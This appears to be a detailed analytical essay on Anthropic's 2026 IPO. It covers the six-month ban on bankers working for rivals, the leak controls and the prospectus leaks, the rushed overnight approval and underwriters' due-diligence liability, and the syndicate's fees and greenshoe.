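The ban makes Anthropic's deal harder to staff, because the senior bankers with the most experience of AI companies are also the most likely to know Anthropic's competitors. Investment banks organise their teams by industry, so a bank's best technology banker would often already cover OpenAI. Anthropic had also told some banks to use only four people, all senior. A bank in this position could hand its OpenAI relationship to someone else for six months, or it could put a less experienced banker on Anthropic's deal. The banker who declined to sign described roughly this difficulty. Wang and Vinn did not report whether that banker stayed on the deal.

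The same banker pointed out that several of Anthropic's peers were also pursuing share sales. The restriction may matter less to OpenAI than one would expect. OpenAI filed confidentially in June, a week after Anthropic, and its lead banks already had separate teams. It has since moved its target from autumn 2026 to 2027, according to the Miami Herald, which cited CNBC. An offering in the second half of 2027 would come after the restriction had expired, but much of the preparation would fall in the spring. OpenAI's banks could do that work with their existing teams, but could not bring in the people who had just spent months explaining an AI company to fund managers and who knew which funds had hesitated and why.

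A bank could find it harder to serve a smaller rival. A private funding round can be arranged in weeks, and a mid-sized bank may have only a few people who know the AI industry. If they had all worked on Anthropic's offering and accepted the restriction, the bank might have to turn the business down.

It is less clear whether the ban covers supervisors. Somebody at Goldman Sachs has to be responsible for both the Anthropic and the OpenAI teams, and banks generally have a senior committee that approves each underwriting. If supervisors count as core members of the deal team, a bank working for both companies would struggle to comply, but if they don't, the ban exempts the people who can see both teams' work. Banks can separate the supervisors too, as Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley did by keeping the overseers of SpaceX's listing away from the other two drafts, but those supervisors eventually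 report to the same people. The senior officers whom Anthropic asked to sign may well have been such supervisors.

### Whether six months is reasonable

Anthropic has not publicly explained the restriction. The most plausible reason is to protect its plans from OpenAI. Bankers had seen financial projections that were not in the S-1, and had probably heard how large investors reacted to the company's pitch. This knowledge could matter, for example, in the dispute over how Anthropic reports revenue. Anthropic counts the full amount customers pay, including the part that later goes to partners such as Amazon and Google, while OpenAI reports revenue after paying Microsoft. OpenAI has told investors that Anthropic's method overstates its revenue by billions of dollars. A banker who had spent the autumn defending that method would know which questions were hardest to answer, and OpenAI would like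 to learn this before its own roadshow.

Projections and product plans also become outdated quickly in AI, so a six-month ban would protect much of their value. A ban of several years would be hard to justify on these grounds.

The list of rivals is harder to defend than the ban's length. OpenAI is an obvious inclusion, but Hugging Face mostly hosts other people's models, and it is not clear how an Anthropic banker would do harm by helping it raise money. Each extra name also shrinks the pool of experienced people who can sign. The bankers and lawyers who spoke to Reuters called exclusivity this broad rare in an IPO, particularly when it applies to individuals. Bankers could fairly add that they already had duties of confidentiality and separate deal teams, and nobody has publicly accused an Anthropic banker of passing secrets to OpenAI. The known leaks went to reporters, and keeping a banker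 from working for Cursor does not prevent those.

### Would it hold up in court?

The only published comment from lawyers on the restriction is that it is rare. No lawyer appears to have said publicly whether a court would enforce the agreement or whether it might break competition law.

Whether a court would enforce the ban would depend on the missing wording. If a bank promised Anthropic to staff its deals in a certain way, courts would usually be reluctant to interfere, because that is a contract between two large businesses. A banker's personal promise looks more like a restraint on someone's livelihood. California, where Anthropic has its headquarters, voids most contracts that stop a person from practising a lawful profession. New York, where many of the bankers presumably work, is more willing to enforce such restraints if they are reasonable, and six months is fairly short.

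A competition complaint would have to show that the restriction made it harder for rivals to raise money. It seems unlikely to have hindered OpenAI much. Even if all 22 banks had used four bankers each and all of them had accepted the terms, the restriction would have covered only 88 people. They would have been among the more useful bankers to hire, but large banks have others, and OpenAI had its own teams in place months earlier. A smaller company might have a better argument if it could show it had lost its usual banker just as it needed to raise money.

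Anthropic may never need to go to court to enforce the ban, because it is likely to sell more shares or issue bonds at some point and could leave out a bank that had broken the agreement.

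## Small teams, tracked documents and leaks

Anthropic had to worry about leaks to the press as well as to its rivals. It sent its draft S-1 to the SEC on 1 June and published the S-1 on 26 October. For the 21 weeks in between, its advisers could read its accounts but the public could not. Reuters saw a draft after 17 weeks.

### Why companies file in secret

Before 2012, an American company that wanted to list had to file its first draft publicly. Competitors, customers and anyone negotiating a contract with the company could read its accounts that day. In 2012 Congress let smaller companies submit drafts confidentially, and in 2017 the SEC extended the option to companies of any size.

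In an SEC review, the staff send written comments on the draft, and the company's lawyers answer them and revise it. This usually takes several rounds and ends when the staff have no more questions. If the review is confidential, the company can fix its mistakes in private or drop the offering without making its finances public. WeWork, which rents out office space, published its prospectus in August 2019 and withdrew its offering the next month. By then, its losses and its founder's dealings with the company were widely known.

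The secrecy is temporary, since the company has to publish its filing before its roadshow and generally also has to release its earlier drafts. But a few months can matter between close competitors. OpenAI filed its own draft confidentially a week after Anthropic, so from late September it could read about Anthropic's finances while its own filing stayed private.

### What came out

On 28 September, *Anthropic's IPO prospectus shows sweeping AI vision, surging costs* (Wang, 2026) described a draft that Reuters had seen. Anthropic's revenue had grown twelvefold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion, and its net loss was nearly $42 billion. It had committed to spend $518 billion on cloud services, computing and infrastructure. In the draft, Anthropic also warned investors about the dangers of AI and more ordinary business risks. Two customers had supplied nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue, and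 many of its largest customers had no long-term contract and could stop spending.

Details of the computing contracts also came out. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s IPO Filing Puts a $518 Billion Price Tag on AI Ambition* (2026), Anthropic must pay most of the $518 billion whether or not it uses the capacity. Dina (2026) also reported in *'We must pay Google the difference'* that the company could not cancel most of these commitments.

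OpenAI's sales staff would probably have cared more about the customers than about the financial accounts, because Anthropic was admitting that its biggest customers, whom the press reports did not name, were free to leave. A cloud company negotiating with Anthropic would have wanted to know how much Anthropic had already promised to others.

The leaked information was due to become public before the roadshow, so competitors got it only about four weeks early. In September, though, nobody could be sure of that timing. Reuters was reporting that the listing would probably slip past the November elections, and Anthropic could still have postponed it until 2027 or dropped it. After 28 September, Anthropic could no longer do either while keeping its finances private.

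A leak also puts figures into circulation that the company can't easily explain. About $34 billion of the 2025 loss was an accounting charge. Anthropic had raised money through financing that could later turn into its shares, and its obligation to those investors grew as the company became more valuable. Accounting rules count that increase as a loss, although no cash leaves the company. Wang explained that the charge was not money spent on the business, but the next day *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026) described Anthropic as "burning cash" and cited the whole $42 billion loss as an example. Wang's article also made an error, saying Anthropic would spend the $518 billion in the coming year, when the commitments run over about a decade. Readers had no prospectus to check these points against. Anthropic declined to comment.

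On October 14, Anthropic's leaders met prospective investors in San Francisco. The law allows such meetings before a roadshow so that companies can gauge interest. The same day, Vinn (2026), in *Anthropic’s Q3 revenue surges 45% to nearly $17 billion*, reported third-quarter revenue of $16.8 billion, citing an investor who had attended.

A week later, Reuters' *Anthropic logged net loss of over $80 billion in first half* (2026) reported the loss, crediting the Wall Street Journal. Later that day, Reuters' *Anthropic logged net loss of over US$80 billion in first half* (2026) put the figure at $80.7 billion, citing a draft prospectus the agency had reviewed. At least two newsrooms therefore had the information. Wang's September article had given no first-half figures, which suggests this was a newer draft. If it was, somebody shared a confidential document with reporters even after the first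 leak had given those involved reason to be careful.

The published S-1 confirmed that the leaked documents were genuine. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, reported the same $80.7 billion loss. But the newsletter writer Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, read the public filing closely and put the computing commitments higher, at roughly $800 billion. Anthropic may have signed more contracts since the draft, or Mowshowitz may have counted some that Reuters had left out. Either way, people who relied on the leaked figure may have greatly underestimated the commitments.

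It is hard to say whether the leaks hurt the sale. By mid-October some investors were considering a valuation of around $1.5 trillion, down from the $2 trillion or more discussed in September, and Reuters linked the change to Anthropic's latest financial disclosures. But investors would have seen the same accounts before the roadshow without the leaks, and AI shares had been falling generally. Investors went on to order many times the number of shares available. The leaks may even have helped by giving them a few weeks to get used to an $80 billion loss, $72 billion of which was another accounting charge.

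### Who had the draft

Reuters has not said who showed it the draft. A banker is an obvious possibility, but many other people see a prospectus before it becomes public, including the company's finance staff and directors, its auditors, the law firms on both sides and usually a financial printer that prepares it for filing. As late as September, press reports named at most five banks as working on the offering or likely to join it, so bankers may have been a smaller share of the people with access than a syndicate of 22 suggests.

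If a lawyer or an employee leaked the draft, Anthropic's two known controls on the banks, the four-banker limit and the tracked documents, would not have prevented it.

Wang and Vinn write that concern about leaks was especially strong after the September leak, and that some of the restrictions were meant to limit leaks. They don't date either control, so Anthropic may have imposed one or both months before the September leak.

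### Four bankers per bank

The four bankers that Anthropic allowed some of its banks were all to be senior, which is not how banks usually staff an IPO.

Banks don't usually publish the size of their deal teams, which varies a lot with the bank's role. A lead bank on a very large IPO can have more than a dozen people working on the deal, while a co-manager may need only a handful. Team members come from at least two departments. Industry bankers know the company and its competitors, while equity capital markets bankers know what fund managers are buying and what they will pay. Each department normally assigns people at several levels, from a managing director down to analysts a year or two out of university.

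The managing director advises the client and phones the important investors. Much of the rest falls to the junior staff. An analyst builds the spreadsheet that compares Anthropic with listed companies, checks figures in the prospectus against the company's records, and keeps the list of unanswered questions. Somebody also has to write the memo for the committee that approves the underwriting and check each new draft for changes. A lot of this happens at night because lawyers tend to send revised drafts at the end of the day.

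Four senior bankers could do this work themselves, but some would not have built a spreadsheet in ten years. The bank pays them to work with investors and the client, and they would have less time for that.

The limit of four people probably applied mostly to banks lower in the syndicate, although Wang and Vinn did not name any of them. A co-manager might hardly have noticed the limit, but Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley could not realistically have run a $90 billion offering with four people each.

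Four bankers at every bank would have made 88, but the limit covered only some banks, so the real number was presumably higher.

Smaller teams reduce the risk of a leak, but halving a team cuts the risk by less than half. Suppose each banker independently has a 1% chance of talking to a reporter (an invented figure). With ten bankers at each of the 22 banks, the chance that at least one talks is 1 − 0.99²²⁰, or about 89%. With four at each bank, it is 1 − 0.99⁸⁸, or about 59%. On these numbers, a leak would have been more likely than not even if every bank had obeyed the limit, without counting any lawyers, auditors or Anthropic staff.

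The calculation also assumes that senior bankers are no more likely to leak than junior ones, which may well be wrong. Reporters who cover Wall Street spend years getting to know managing directors, who have more to tell them. Managing directors also have more to lose, which might make them more careful, but I would not rely much on seniority as a safeguard.

A short list of names makes a leak easier to investigate. It also means fewer people learn what a competitor would want to know, which was the concern behind the restriction on working for rivals.

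All of this depends on the banks keeping to the limit, and one person told Wang and Vinn that the banks had found a way around it. Wang and Vinn don't say how. A bank could have given Anthropic four names and had unlisted analysts work for those four. It could also have decided, plausibly, that its lawyers, compliance staff and approval committee did not count as bankers working on the deal. If unlisted juniors did work on the offering, the limit may have made leaks harder to trace, because Anthropic's list of readers would have been incomplete.

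### Reading the prospectus on NetRoadshow

Anthropic shared documents with most of its banks through NetRoadshow, a platform best known for showing roadshow presentations to investors online. Banks ordinarily receive drafts of a prospectus as PDFs, usually by email and with the latest changes marked. Tracked viewing is common elsewhere in deals. A company for sale, for instance, often puts its contracts in an online "data room" that records who visits. Tracked viewing is less suited to the working drafts of a prospectus, which bankers have to read repeatedly, comment on and approve.

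NetRoadshow logs who has opened a document and which pages they looked at. The log would be most useful for tracing a leak from a page that few people need to read. If a reporter published an obscure clause from one contract and only six bankers had opened that page, Anthropic would have six people to ask about it. Most of what Reuters published in September covered revenue, losses and the main risks, which are among the most widely read parts of any prospectus. The bankers would have needed to read those parts to do their jobs, so the log would be less useful for finding the source.

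The log also records only which account opened the draft. If an analyst read it on a managing director's login, the log would show the managing director's name. A bank with only four approved readers had more reason to share a login, so the limit on readers could have made the log less accurate.

Each document also carried the individual banker's name as a watermark, which might well discourage the banker from forwarding or photographing a page. But Anthropic could trace a page only if it saw the copy, and a reporter can write down the numbers from a marked page without showing anyone the watermark. Reuters' September article described the draft in the reporter's own words and did not reproduce its pages.

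An older way to identify a leaker is to give each reader a slightly different text, so that a published quotation can be traced to one person. This works better for an internal memo than for a prospectus, because the banks all have to approve the same words and figures. Nobody has reported that Anthropic tried it.

NetRoadshow also stopped bankers from saving copies, which probably helps most against carelessness. A banker with a saved PDF might email it to the wrong address, lose the laptop it is on, or still have it after moving to another firm. Someone who wants to leak a document can still photograph the screen.

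According to one of Wang and Vinn's sources, the block on saving also helped make the bankers' work harder. Without a file, a banker can't mark up a draft on a plane or use software to compare it with the previous version, and passing a chapter to a colleague takes longer. Banks also like to keep the drafts they have reviewed so they can show what they checked if investors sue. In such a case, the investors' lawyers could use the log against a bank if it showed, for example, that the bank's team had opened only 40 of 300 pages.

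### Leaks from memory, and leaks by email

Tracking a document does not stop someone who has read it from repeating what it said. A banker could easily remember "Revenue was $4.6 billion" and repeat it on the phone months after last opening the page. The third-quarter figure leaked in much this way, when an investor who had attended a meeting told Vinn about it. A limit on bankers would not have prevented that leak.

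Anthropic used the platform with most but not all of the banks, and some documents bypassed it. On 9 November, for example, a law firm sent the banks a PDF with mistaken terms, and a newsletter described the PDF two days later.

Wang and Vinn report that leaks continued to appear in the press despite NetRoadshow. This is some evidence against the controls, but not strong evidence. Without knowing when Anthropic introduced them, one can't compare the leaks before and after. Reporters may also have obtained the October draft from someone the controls did not cover. And one can't count the bankers who decided against leaking a page because it had their name on it. Reporters described the drafts but do not appear to have published one in full. The watermarks may be part of the reason, although reporters often avoid publishing documents anyway to protect their sources.

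I suspect NetRoadshow did some good and the four-banker limit did very little. The platform at least made passing on a document riskier and would have prevented some accidental leaks. The limit covered only part of the syndicate, and if the banks evaded it as easily as Reuters' source implied, it mostly took junior staff off the official list without reducing the work.

The rules were hardest on the bankers, who had to read long documents on a restrictive platform, in some cases without their usual junior help, when the offering was already short of time. The rules also gave them something to complain about. Once the shares were trading, people close to the deal told Reuters about the limit, the watermarks and even the offering's internal code name, Project Lantern.

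## Late documents and the banks' duty to check the prospectus

Bankers on the Anthropic offering also complained that they had too little time. Wang and Vinn's sources described a compressed timetable, last-minute changes, late financial projections and rushed document approvals. These problems are more serious for underwriters than for most advisers, because investors can sue underwriters over a misleading prospectus and their main defence is that they checked it properly.

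### The night before the roadshow

Anthropic planned to file an amended registration statement (S-1/A) with its price range on Tuesday, 10 November, and to start its roadshow the same day. Every bank in the syndicate had to approve the draft first.

On Monday night, a law firm working on the deal emailed the banks a PDF about the sale of shares in Canada. Companies that sell to Canadian investors often add a few pages to the American prospectus to meet Canadian rules, so the PDF may have included the whole draft. The banks soon received another email telling them to disregard the PDF because its price range and share numbers were wrong. Reuters saw the emails and reported the withdrawal that night. *Anthropic retracts $69.3 bn IPO figures, says revised details to follow* (Business Standard, 2026) repeats that report's figures, which differ from those Anthropic announced the next morning.

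| | Withdrawn PDF | Filed on 10 November |
|---|---|---|
| Shares | About 867 million | 825 million |
| Price range | $70 to $80 | $70 to $78 |
| Proceeds at the top of the range | $69.3 billion | $64.4 billion |
| Proceeds at the middle of the range | $65.0 billion | $61.1 billion |

The withdrawn figures probably reflected a slightly larger offering that Anthropic had since scaled back, rather than typing errors. Companies often set the number of shares by dividing the amount they want to raise by the middle of the price range, and Anthropic evidently did this for the terms it filed. At $74 a share, the 801,351,354 shares Anthropic was selling come to $59.3 billion, and the 23,648,646 from existing shareholders come to $1.75 billion. The PDF's 867 million shares also come to a round sum, almost exactly $65 billion at $75 a share.

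The market gave Anthropic reason to do so. The Nasdaq had fallen 5.5% the week before, Nolan reported, and shares in Nvidia, which had agreed to buy Anthropic stock at the offer price, fell more than 4% on the Monday. Some investors were talking about a valuation of $1.1 trillion to $1.3 trillion, according to a Bloomberg report that Business Standard cited. If Anthropic and its lead banks were still adjusting the terms that day, a lawyer could easily have sent out a version that was a few hours old. (The shares eventually sold for $83, above both ranges.)

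Second-hand accounts of the Reuters investigation differ on when the correct filing reached the banks. Some give 11 p.m. New York time, while *Anthropic's Record IPO Came With Four-Banker Teams, Six-Month Rival Bans* (Faisal, 2026) gives around 2 a.m. These may be the same moment, since 11 p.m. in San Francisco, where Anthropic is based, is 2 a.m. in New York. A Business Standard article published at 11:17 p.m. New York time also fits the later time because it described the corrected filing as still to come, although it was relaying a Reuters report from earlier in the evening.

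The SEC's electronic filing system opens at 6 a.m., and ABC News' *Anthropic seeks $70 to $78 a share in new IPO filing* (2026) appeared at 8:11 a.m. If the draft arrived at 2 a.m., the banks had between four and six hours to approve it. Anthropic last edited its announcement at 6:32 a.m., which suggests the banks had closer to four.

Besides the price range, the banks had to approve an updated revenue figure and a new warning about the pace of AI development. The amendment put Anthropic's annualised revenue, which projects recent sales over a full year, at about $81 billion at the end of October, up from roughly $71 billion in late September. The warning concerned a threshold in Anthropic's safety policy, at which AI's own contribution to research has roughly doubled the speed of AI progress. The company told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold, although no current model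 had. A bank would want to see the sales data behind the revenue figure and the internal estimates behind the warning. The lead banks had probably seen both well before Monday night, but it is less clear whether the other 20 had.

### Where the time went

The complaint about a compressed timetable is a little surprising, because Anthropic had submitted its first draft to the SEC more than five months before the roadshow. In August, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that the company might file publicly by the end of that month. It filed on 26 October, about eight weeks later than that, and its shares began trading 24 days after the filing.

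The banks also had a new set of quarterly accounts to examine about a week before the roadshow. Under SEC rules, the latest accounts in an IPO prospectus generally have to be less than 135 days old when the registration statement takes effect. Accounts to the end of June would have been too old from around 12 November, six days before Anthropic's registration statement took effect. Fortune reported on 2 November that an updated filing contained third-quarter results, showing slower growth and higher costs.

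Anthropic could have waited until January, but AI shares might have fallen further by then. Investors were already asking that week whether it could still list in November. If the offering had missed the middle of the month, it would also have run into Thanksgiving, when fund managers are hard to reach. Hurrying may well have been the better choice for the company, though much of the extra work fell on its advisers.

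### Why the projections mattered

Late projections are a more serious complaint than late hours, because investors based their valuations on Anthropic's revenue forecast for 2028, reportedly $190 billion to $200 billion. The company's past accounts gave them little to go on. At the top of the price range, Anthropic was worth about $1.4 trillion, or roughly seven times that forecast. If investors kept to that multiple, a $10 billion change in the forecast would change the valuation by about $70 billion, more than the offering was then expected to raise.

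Forecasts like this seldom appear in an American IPO prospectus. Federal law protects listed companies from many lawsuits over their forecasts, but that protection doesn't cover IPOs, so companies leave forecasts out of the prospectus and usually give them to the banks instead. Research analysts at each bank build their own models with the company's guidance and explain them to fund managers. A bank that gets the numbers late has less time to build its model and may repeat the company's story to investors without testing it.

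Facebook's offering in 2012 shows what can go wrong when forecasts change late. During the roadshow, Facebook warned in an amended prospectus that its number of users was growing faster than its advertising, and it guided the banks' analysts towards lower revenue estimates. Several analysts cut their forecasts, and some large investors heard about the cuts, but most individual investors did not. The shares fell soon after listing, investors sued, and Massachusetts fined Morgan Stanley, the lead underwriter, $5 million over its dealings with the analysts.

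Projections also help the banks check the prospectus. A prospectus has to discuss whether a company can meet obligations as large as Anthropic's computing contracts. The banks could not easily judge that discussion without knowing how much revenue Anthropic expected and what would happen if revenue fell short.

Wang and Vinn do not say how late the projections were or which banks had to wait for them. The delay would have been a real problem if the lead banks were still waiting when they advised on the price range, but only an inconvenience if they had the projections in September and a co-manager got them in November. The second case seems likelier, because Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley could hardly have discussed a valuation with investors in October without a forecast.

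### What the law requires of an underwriter

Section 11 of the US Securities Act of 1933 lets investors sue if a registration statement misstated a material fact or left out one needed to keep it from being misleading. A fact is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. Investors can sue the company, its directors, the accountants who certified its figures, and every underwriter. They don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them.

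The company has almost no defence once investors prove a material error, however careful it was. An underwriter can escape liability by proving its due diligence, and the standard depends on who vouched for the statement:

- For most of the document, the underwriter must have made a reasonable investigation and had reasonable grounds to believe, and actually believed, that the statements were true.
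- For parts that rest on an expert's authority, such as accounts certified by an auditor, it needs only to have had no reasonable ground to doubt them, and not to have doubted them.

Anthropic's audited results for 2025 would fall under the easier standard, while its unaudited third-quarter results, annualised revenue for October and warning about AI progress would fall under the harder one. The banks therefore had to check the most recent information in the prospectus most carefully themselves.

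"Reasonable" means what a prudent person would do in managing their own property. An SEC rule adds circumstances that courts should consider, including the underwriter's role in the offering and its access to information about the company.

The sums at stake are far larger than the banks' fees, which total a little over half a billion dollars. Investors can generally recover what they paid, up to the offer price, minus what the shares were worth when they sued or, if they had already sold, the sale price. If a serious misstatement came to light and the shares fell from $83 to $60, the loss on all 1.127 billion shares would be about $26 billion. An underwriter's liability is normally capped at the total offer price of the shares it underwrote, but a bank with only 5 million shares could still owe up to $415 million. Companies usually promise to cover their underwriters' losses in such cases,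 but courts have sometimes refused to enforce those promises, and the company may be short of money by then.

### Two cases about checking

The classic decision on due diligence is *Escott v. BarChris Construction Corp.*, from a federal court in New York in 1968. BarChris, which built bowling alleys, sold bonds to the public in 1961 and went bankrupt the next year. Its prospectus had reported a backlog of $6.9 million in orders, when the correct figure was $2.4 million.

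The lead underwriter, Drexel, had asked BarChris's managers sensible questions and believed their answers. Its law firm sent an associate who had been admitted to the bar three months earlier to look through BarChris's records, but he did not read the customer contracts behind the backlog figure. The judge held that underwriters must make some reasonable attempt to verify what a company's officers and lawyers tell them. The underwriters' defence failed, except for the audited figures.

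The other underwriters in the BarChris syndicate did no checking of their own and relied on Drexel's investigation. That investigation was inadequate, so their defence failed too. The judge did not decide whether an adequate investigation by Drexel would have protected them.

*In re WorldCom, Inc. Securities Litigation* (2004) limited how far underwriters could rely on auditors. WorldCom, a telephone company, sold about $17 billion of bonds in 2000 and 2001 and later turned out to have falsified its accounts. Its banks argued that they had relied on the auditor, Arthur Andersen. The judge ruled that underwriters cannot rely even on audited accounts if they find "red flags", signs that would make a careful person ask questions. One possible red flag was that WorldCom reported much lower network costs, relative to its revenue, than its competitors did. The judge also ruled that an auditor's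 letter about unaudited quarterly figures does not make those figures expert material.

Investors in WorldCom's bonds also complained that the banks had held only a few conversations with the company and accepted formulaic answers. The judge left it to a jury to decide whether the banks' investigation had been reasonable, but the banks settled first, for about $6 billion in total. The settlements also covered some other claims, and banks that had underwritten small amounts paid too.

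### Whether Anthropic's terms could weaken the defence

Investors' lawyers could give an unflattering account of Anthropic's offering. Some banks had only four people on the deal, most had to read documents on NetRoadshow without saving copies, the projections came late, and the banks approved a changed filing early in the morning. The banks would bear the burden of proof, so gaps in their records would weaken their defense.

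The overnight approval is less damaging than it sounds. A court would judge the banks' investigation as of 18 November, when the registration statement took effect. A banker who had only skimmed the new pages at 4 a.m. on the 10th had eight days to read them properly and ask for a correction. Underwriters also normally question the company and its auditors again just before pricing and before closing. But correcting a prospectus gets more awkward once the roadshow has started, and some of the smaller banks may never have gone back to it.

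The four-banker limit would also be a fairly weak point against the banks. Section 11 doesn't set a minimum number of investigators, and the underwriters' lawyers do much of the checking of contracts and minutes. The lawyer who failed to read BarChris's contracts was a beginner, so a small senior team is not obviously worse than a large junior one. The limit would matter more if a bank had been short of people and skipped checks it would usually make.

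A bank could argue that Anthropic had restricted its access to documents, since under the SEC's rule, courts consider what information was available. This argument seems unlikely to succeed on its own, because a bank that has seen too little can refuse to sign the underwriting agreement, and a judge might well ask why it didn't. No Anthropic banker has publicly complained of being refused a document needed to check the prospectus. The known complaints are that documents came late and were inconvenient to use.

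The late projections could do more harm if the lead banks received them late. A bank that did not have the forecasts in time would struggle to show that it had tested whether Anthropic could afford its computing contracts. The lateness might also be a red flag in itself, though a company growing this quickly could have had trouble settling on a forecast.

The dispute with OpenAI over how Anthropic counts revenue is a more obvious red flag, because a competitor was pointing out the difference that the banks in WorldCom had to spot for themselves. Anthropic's method may be proper, and the auditors had presumably accepted it for the 2025 accounts, but the banks would need to show that they had looked into the criticism.

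Bankers can fairly reply to most of this that the lead banks and their lawyers investigate for months and the rest of the syndicate relies on them. Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had reportedly been the lead banks since June, so by November they should have read the main contracts, questioned the auditors and gone through many drafts. The 2 a.m. document was presumably the last of these drafts, with a limited number of changes.

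Smaller banks usually rely on the leads, and it would be wasteful for 22 banks to question the same finance chief separately. The SEC accepted this division of work in guidance from 1972, but it expects the other underwriters to satisfy themselves that the lead's investigation is adequate. They can do this by joining the calls with management and asking what the leads checked. A bank that joined the syndicate in the autumn, as many may have, would have had less opportunity to do so.

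A small bank's liability therefore depends mostly on how well Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley investigated. If they investigated well, a court would probably forgive a co-manager for approving the final draft in four hours. But a co-manager that relied on a bad investigation would probably lose its defence even if it had spent a week on the draft.

A rushed approval does not show that the prospectus was defective. Tired people can approve an accurate document, and months of careful work can miss a fraud. The law firm's mistake is no evidence against the prospectus either, because somebody caught it within hours and the wrong figures never reached the S-1/A. The quality of the banks' investigation would become a legal question only if investors could point to a material misstatement. Under the Securities Act, they must sue within one year of when they discovered the misstatement, or should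 have, and within three years of the offering, so by November 2029 at the latest.

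## Fees and the option to sell extra shares

Anthropic's 22 banks earned about $550 million for their work and its legal risk. SpaceX's banks had earned $500 million in June. Few IPOs have paid banks more in dollars, but Ritter, the University of Florida professor, told Tully that the two companies paid the lowest percentage fees he had ever seen.

### Fifty-six cents a share

Investors paid $83 for each Anthropic share. The banks kept about 56 cents of that as their underwriting discount and passed on the other $82.44. EconoTimes' *Anthropic and SpaceX IPOs Generate About $1.05 Billion in Fees* (2026) gives the exact discount from the final prospectus as $0.56122 per share. The discount was included in the share price, so investors weren't billed for it separately. On the 980 million shares of the base offering, which excludes the extra shares sold under the greenshoe, it came to just under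 $550 million, or 0.68% of the $81.3 billion investors paid.

Each seller gives up the discount on its own shares, so Anthropic paid $536.7 million of the fee and the existing shareholders who also sold shares paid $13.3 million.

Anthropic's discount of $0.56122 a share looks like the result of dividing $550 million by 980 million shares. SpaceX's $500 million divided by 555,555,555 shares comes to 90 cents. Both companies therefore seem to have agreed on a round sum with their banks and worked out the discount afterwards. It is unclear when Anthropic agreed on its sum. If it was before 18 November, when the company raised the price and added 155 million shares, the banks had been expecting about 0.9% of a $61 billion offering and then sold a third more stock by value for the same fee.

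The banks divided the fee very unevenly. Chittum took the lead banks' share from the prospectus, confirmed it with a source, and estimated the other banks' shares from how much of the offering each had agreed to underwrite.

| Bank | Share of the base offering | Fee |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman Sachs | 20.5% | $113 million |
| Morgan Stanley | 20.5% | $113 million |
| JPMorgan | 10% | about $55 million |
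| Citigroup | 10% | about $55 million |
| Bank of America | 3% | about $16.5 million |
| The other 17 banks | 36% | about $198 million together |

The banks in the last row earned less than $12 million each on average, and the co-managers presumably got much less. A bank's title was a poor guide to its fee. Citigroup and Bank of America were both book-running managers, but Citigroup earned more than three times as much.

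The banks learned their allocations only shortly before pricing, according to a Reuters report cited by EconoTimes. Most of them had probably worked for weeks by then without knowing their share. SpaceX's banks signed on without knowing the total fee, but nobody has reported that Anthropic's banks did the same.

Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, the lead banks, had each earned more than $330 million from American IPOs in 2026 before Anthropic's. The fees from Anthropic's offering may have added as much as a third to each bank's total.

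### Why the biggest offerings pay the lowest rates

Mid-sized American companies pay a far higher percentage. In *The Seven Percent Solution* (2000), Hsuan-Chi Chen and Jay Ritter studied American IPOs from 1985 to 1998. In the last few years of that period, more than 90% of companies raising between $20 million and $80 million paid exactly 7%. At that rate, Anthropic would have paid its banks $5.7 billion.

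Chen and Ritter found the uniformity suspicious. An $80 million offering does not cost a bank four times as much to run as a $20 million one, so banks that competed on price should have charged a lower rate on the larger offering. They thought the banks were avoiding price competition, though not necessarily by conspiring. Robert Hansen looked for signs of collusion in *Do Investment Banks Compete in IPOs?* (2001) and found little. He argued that banks competed on reputation and service instead.

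Above that range the rate falls, and much of the reason is that the banks' costs grow more slowly than the offering. A lot of the checking and drafting has to be done whether the company wants $100 million or $80 billion. Selling also gets cheaper per dollar, because a fund that orders $1 billion of shares doesn't need a hundred times as many phone calls as one that orders $10 million. The rate doesn't approach zero, because other costs do grow with the offering. The banks could owe investors more if the prospectus turned out to be misleading, and they would be stuck with more shares if buyers backed out.

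Matt Kennedy of Renaissance Capital, an IPO research firm, told Chittum that Anthropic's offering generated roughly 30 to 40 times the commissions of a typical IPO. By that estimate, a typical fee is $14 million to $18 million, which at a 7% fee rate implies an offering of $200 million to $260 million. Anthropic's offering was 300 to 400 times that size.

The rates on some earlier large offerings help to show whether Anthropic's was out of line. (The amounts leave out extra shares.)

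| Offering | Year | Amount raised | Fee | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visa | 2008 | $17.9 billion | $500 million | 2.8% |
| General Motors | 2010 | $15.8 billion | $118 million | 0.75% |
| Facebook | 2012 | $16.0 billion | $176 million | 1.1% |
| Alibaba | 2014 | $21.8 billion | $261 million | 1.2% |
| SpaceX | 2026 | $75.0 billion | $500 million | 0.67% |
| Anthropic | 2026 | $81.3 billion | $550 million | 0.68% |

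A rough test of the effect of size starts with a $100 million offering, which pays $7 million at a 7% fee. Anthropic's offering was about 813 times as large and paid about 79 times as much. If fees rise steadily between those two points, they grow about four and a half times whenever the offering grows tenfold. An offering the size of Facebook's should then pay about 1.2%, and one the size of Alibaba's about 1.1%. Facebook paid 1.1% and Alibaba 1.2%. The estimate uses only two points, one of them Anthropic's own, but it suggests that Anthropic's rate continued an old pattern.

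Visa and General Motors are both far from the line, on opposite sides, and both had unusual owners. Banks owned Visa, and its largest shareholder, JPMorgan, was also one of its lead underwriters. Visa also sold its shares in March 2008, a bad time to negotiate fees because the investment bank Bear Stearns had collapsed days earlier. The main seller of General Motors shares was the US Treasury, which had rescued the carmaker and, not long before, many of the banks that wanted to underwrite the sale.

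Fees therefore depend on bargaining as well as size, and the two effects are hard to separate. A very large company costs banks less to serve per dollar raised, and every major bank competes to serve it. General Motors got nearly the same rate as Anthropic in 2010 on an offering a fifth as large. Anthropic's rate of 0.68% is thus weak evidence that AI companies have some new power over banks.

Anthropic paid its banks a slightly higher rate than SpaceX did, on a slightly larger offering, but the difference was worth only about $8 million.

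### How the greenshoe works

The greenshoe takes its name from the Green Shoe Manufacturing Company, which had the first one. It lets the banks sell more shares than the base offering contains and decide later where to get the rest. In Anthropic's case it worked like this:

1. The banks agreed to buy 980 million shares for the base offering but sold investors 1.127 billion at $83. The extra 147 million were 15% of the base offering, the most that American rules normally allow.
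2. The banks now owed investors 147 million shares that they did not have. In market language, they were "short" by that amount.
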